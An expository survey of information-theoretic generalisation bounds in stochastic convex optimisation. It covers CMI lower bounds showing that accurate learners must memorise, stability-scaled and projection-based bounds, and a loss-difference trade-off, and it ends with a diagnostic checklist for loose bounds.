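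For this population, however, the loss typically varies by much less than its range. For a fixed $w$, the loss on a fresh record varies only through $2\langle w,Z'\rangle$, a sum of many small independent terms, and is subgaussian with $\sigma=2/\sqrt d=0.02$. With this $\sigma$, the bound falls to 0.2. If one also uses the sample mean's length, which is only about 0.1, the bound falls to about 0.02, the true gap. So high information makes the bound loose for an analyst who knows only the range or slope of the loss, but not necessarily for one who knows the population.

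Livni left open whether CMI could do better, specifically whether any algorithm with excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$ could have a CMI below order $\sqrt n$. Training on $\sqrt n$ randomly chosen records limits CMI to $\sqrt n\ln2$ and gives a dimension-free bound, but only of order $n^{-1/4}$.

### Accurate algorithms that must memorise

Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that the answer is no. They use the same kind of records with the linear loss $-\langle w,z\rangle$ and outputs of length at most 1. If $d$ is at least of order $n^2\ln n$, then for every algorithm that reaches an excess risk of $\varepsilon$, except with probability at most $\varepsilon$, some population has

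$$\mathrm{CMI}\ge\frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The best algorithms need about $1/\varepsilon^2$ records. At that sample size, CMI is of order $n$ and the CMI bound is a constant. Adding $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ to the loss makes it strongly convex, and about $1/\varepsilon$ records are enough. The lower bound on CMI falls to order $1/\varepsilon$, so the CMI bound is again a constant. Conditioning on one pair at a time gives the same rates.

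The proof scores each candidate record by a weighted inner product between the output and the record's deviation from the population mean. A ghost record is independent of the output, so its score is negligible in high dimensions. A fingerprinting lemma shows that the scores of the training records add up to at least order $\varepsilon$. Their squares add up to at most order $\varepsilon^4$, so a few large scores cannot make up the whole sum. At least about $\varepsilon^2/\varepsilon^4=1/\varepsilon^2$ training records must therefore have a noticeably high score, and each such score reveals the record's coin.

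Attias and colleagues use a recall game to show that an adversary can identify many training records from the output, so the large CMI does not come only from a faint trace of every record. The adversary knows the population and the output, receives one record at a time, and must say whether the algorithm trained on it. If $d$ is at least of order $n^2\ln(n/\xi)$, the adversary has only a chance $\xi$, which can be arbitrarily small, of wrongly flagging any of $n$ fresh records. It still identifies about $1/\varepsilon^2$ training records with constant probability, which is a constant fraction of the sample at the optimal sample size.

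"Memorising" here means that an adversary can recognise a training record, not that anyone could reconstruct it from the weights. The adversary also needs to know the population mean, and the theorem proves only that there is some population for which this happens.

The lower bound is tight in its dependence on $\varepsilon$, because an algorithm can train on a random subset of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ records and ignore the rest, which keeps CMI at about $1/\varepsilon^2$ however many records there are. The CMI bound therefore becomes useful again once there are about $1/\varepsilon^4$ records. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants, 100 records are enough to learn, but the bound is useful only with 10,000 or more.

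The result also limits how stable a learning algorithm can be. Total-variation stability with parameter $\eta$ keeps CMI below $n\eta$, and ALKL stability gives a bound of the same form, so neither parameter can tend to zero when CMI has to be of order $n$. KL stability implies ALKL stability, so its parameter cannot tend to zero either. Any measure that constrains the whole output distribution is therefore too strict for this problem, although stability of the loss is not. Compression schemes similarly fail because they would have to keep a constant fraction of the sample.

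### Changing the scale or the model

Wang and Mao address the gradient-descent example in another 2023 paper, *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*. They leave the algorithm unchanged and replace the range of the loss in the bound with a stability parameter.

The swapping identity uses a fresh record and two outputs, one trained with that record in the sample and one trained without it. A coin flip decides the order of the outputs, and $I$ is the information that the record gives about the coin when both outputs are known. If swapping one training record changes the loss by at most $u$ at any point, the Donsker–Varadhan formula limits the expected gap to $u\sqrt{2I}$. This bound is never more than $1.18u$, because the coin holds only $\ln2$ nats. In the example, $u$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$ for gradient descent, so the bound has the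 right rate.

The same reasoning covers other convex problems, including those of Livni and of Attias and colleagues, whenever the algorithm has a small $u$. It gives no useful bound for an accurate algorithm whose $u$ is not small. The information also contributes little, because swapping alone limits the gap to $u$, and the new factor improves on that only when $I$ is below half a nat.

In *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) replace the learned model with an auxiliary one, but only in the proof. They project the weights onto a few random directions, add noise to the result or round it, and map it back to the original space. Their bound is the CMI bound for the auxiliary model plus the difference between the two models' expected generalisation gaps.

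For the linear loss, projecting the weights $w$ onto one random direction is enough. Let $v$ be a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The number $\langle v,w\rangle$ has typical size at most 1, so adding noise of constant size limits the information the noisy number carries to a constant number of nats in any dimension. Multiplying the noisy number by $v$ gives a vector whose average over $v$ and the noise is $w$. The generalisation gap is linear in the weights, so replacing $w$ with this vector leaves the expected gap unchanged.

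This approach yields a bound of $8LR/\sqrt n$ for every algorithm, dimension and population of records with length at most 1. It covers both problems of Attias and colleagues and also Livni's, because terms such as $\|w\|^2$ cancel out of the gap. For the strongly convex problems, it does not give the faster rate of $1/n$ that good algorithms achieve. On the linear loss, the gap is $L\langle w,\bar Z-\bar\mu\rangle$, so an elementary argument shows that it averages at most $LR/\sqrt n$, an eighth of the new bound. The method is more useful for problems where no such elementary argument is available. Sefidgaran and colleagues extend it to a class of non-convex losses, with a rate of $n^{-1/4}$. They also report that an earlier compression argument by Sefidgaran and Zaidi gives a bound of order $1/n$ on the gradient-descent example.

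They conclude that memorisation is not necessary for good generalisation. For any algorithm on the linear problem, they construct an auxiliary algorithm with almost the same expected generalisation gap. If an adversary recognises a constant fraction of the auxiliary algorithm's training records with some probability, it must mistake a fresh record for a training record with at least that probability.

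This is consistent with the result of Attias and colleagues, because the auxiliary output can lie outside the unit ball. With 1,000 records and $n^2\ln n$ coordinates, the one-direction version typically has a length in the hundreds or thousands. A small gap is also easier to achieve than accuracy, since an algorithm that ignores its data has no gap and memorises nothing. Sefidgaran and colleagues do have a version that preserves the population risk, but under a linear loss, longer vectors can lower the risk without limit. Attias and colleagues also analyse a loss that penalises distance outside the ball, and there the lower bound holds even for algorithms with unrestricted outputs. Any algorithm that is accurate on that problem at the optimal sample size must memorise.

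### The trade-off for loss differences

These lower bounds concern the information in the weights. Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, proves that accuracy also requires information in the loss differences. The earlier results did not rule out tight bounds based on loss differences because, by data processing, the losses reveal no more than the weights and could reveal much less.

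The theorem covers losses of the form $\phi(\langle w,z\rangle)+g(w)$, where $\phi$ is smooth and convex with a nonzero slope at zero, as the logistic loss is. The regulariser $g$ must curve and grow at the same power $r\ge2$ of the distance. The records are again independent signs, the dimension is at least a constant times $n$, and the sample size is of the optimal order, $\varepsilon^{-2+2/r}$. Suppose an algorithm has outputs of length at most 1 and an expected excess risk of at most $\varepsilon$ on every population in the family. If an observer sees the loss differences blurred by independent normal noise of standard deviation $\tau$, their information about the coins on the worst population is of exact order

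$$\frac{n}{1+(\tau/\varepsilon)^2}.$$

Without noise, this is a constant amount per pair. The same result holds without a regulariser, at the sample size $1/\varepsilon^2$. It also lowers the dimension at which the weights of an accurate learner must have CMI of order $n$, from about $n^2\ln n$ to a multiple of $n$. Yueksel verified the main results in Lean.

The proof shows that accuracy forces the ghost's loss to exceed the training record's loss by order $\varepsilon$ on average, and that the typical size of the difference is also of order $\varepsilon$. The sign of the difference is therefore a good clue to the coin. For example, with $\phi(t)=-t$ and $g(w)=\tfrac12\|w\|^2$, minimising the sample risk returns the sample mean. Each ghost's loss then exceeds its partner's by about $1/n$, with fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt{nd}$. In the one-dimensional example of the sample mean, fluctuations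 of size 2 hid an average difference of 0.02, but when $d$ is much larger than $n$, the fluctuations are too small to hide the average difference.

In simulations with $d=64n$ and up to 3,000 records, the differences revealed about 0.9 of each coin's one bit. Bounds like those Wang and Mao derived from loss differences, scaled by the range of the loss, stayed above 2, while the true gap fell to about 0.0003. The theorem's own constants are much weaker, since its lower and upper limits differ by a factor of about 16,000 in this example.

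The result therefore rules out one repair. Measuring losses instead of weights cannot rescue a range-scaled bound on these problems, and neither can removing the square root. Dividing by the typical size of a loss difference does restore the right order. But the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|\mathrm{gen}|\le\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\Delta_i^2}$$

without any information term, where $\Delta_i$ is the loss difference in pair $i$. In the simulations with the sample mean, this was only 12 to 13 per cent above the true gap.

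The trade-off does not rule out either of the two replies. Stability-scaled bounds can stay small when the information per record is constant, because they multiply it by a small number, and the projection method measures the information in a different model. Yueksel states that the theorem bounds neither. The theorem also does not cover larger samples. Its dimension condition is necessary up to a logarithm.

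| Problem | Algorithms covered | Information on some population | Size of the problem | Limit on the expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Proper and consistent | $I(S;W)$ of order $\ln\ln N/n^2$ | $N$ points | $2/(n+1)$ |
| Convex loss, Haghifam and colleagues | Gradient descent, $2n^2$ steps | CMI of order $n$ | $d=1.5\,n^22^n$ | Order $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Squared distance, Livni | Every accurate one | $I(S;W)$ of order $d/(\varepsilon^5n^6)$ | Any $d$ | $2/\sqrt n$ |
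| Linear loss, Attias and colleagues | Every accurate one | CMI of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $d$ of order $n^2\ln n$ | $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Smooth linear predictors, Yueksel | Every accurate one with outputs in the unit ball | Order $n$ in the loss differences | $d$ of order $n$ | Order $1/\sqrt n$ |

### Telling the two kinds of looseness apart

An analyst with a disappointing bound can work through these checks:

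1. Estimate the gap itself from unused records, or limit it by an elementary argument. If it is close to the bound, the bound is not loose.
2. Apply the rounding test from the sample-mean example. If it points to numerical precision, CMI or rounding should help.
3. Simulate a small version of the problem with a known population and calculate the information exactly. If the exact figure gives a good bound, look for a better upper limit on the information.
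4. If the exact figure is also large, train on one record from each of many pairs and try to guess which one. Guesses that are right 90 per cent of the time imply at least 0.37 nats per pair. For a loss between 0 and 1, no calculation can then bring the basic CMI bound for this algorithm below 0.86.
5. Try other algorithms, including one that trains on a random subset. If one of them is equally accurate and reveals much less, the first algorithm was at fault. If accuracy always falls with the information, suspect the problem itself, especially when there are at least as many dimensions as records. Only a lower bound for all algorithms can confirm the suspicion.
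6. Compare the typical loss difference within a pair with the range of the loss. If it is far smaller, replace the range with a stability parameter or the root-mean-square difference.
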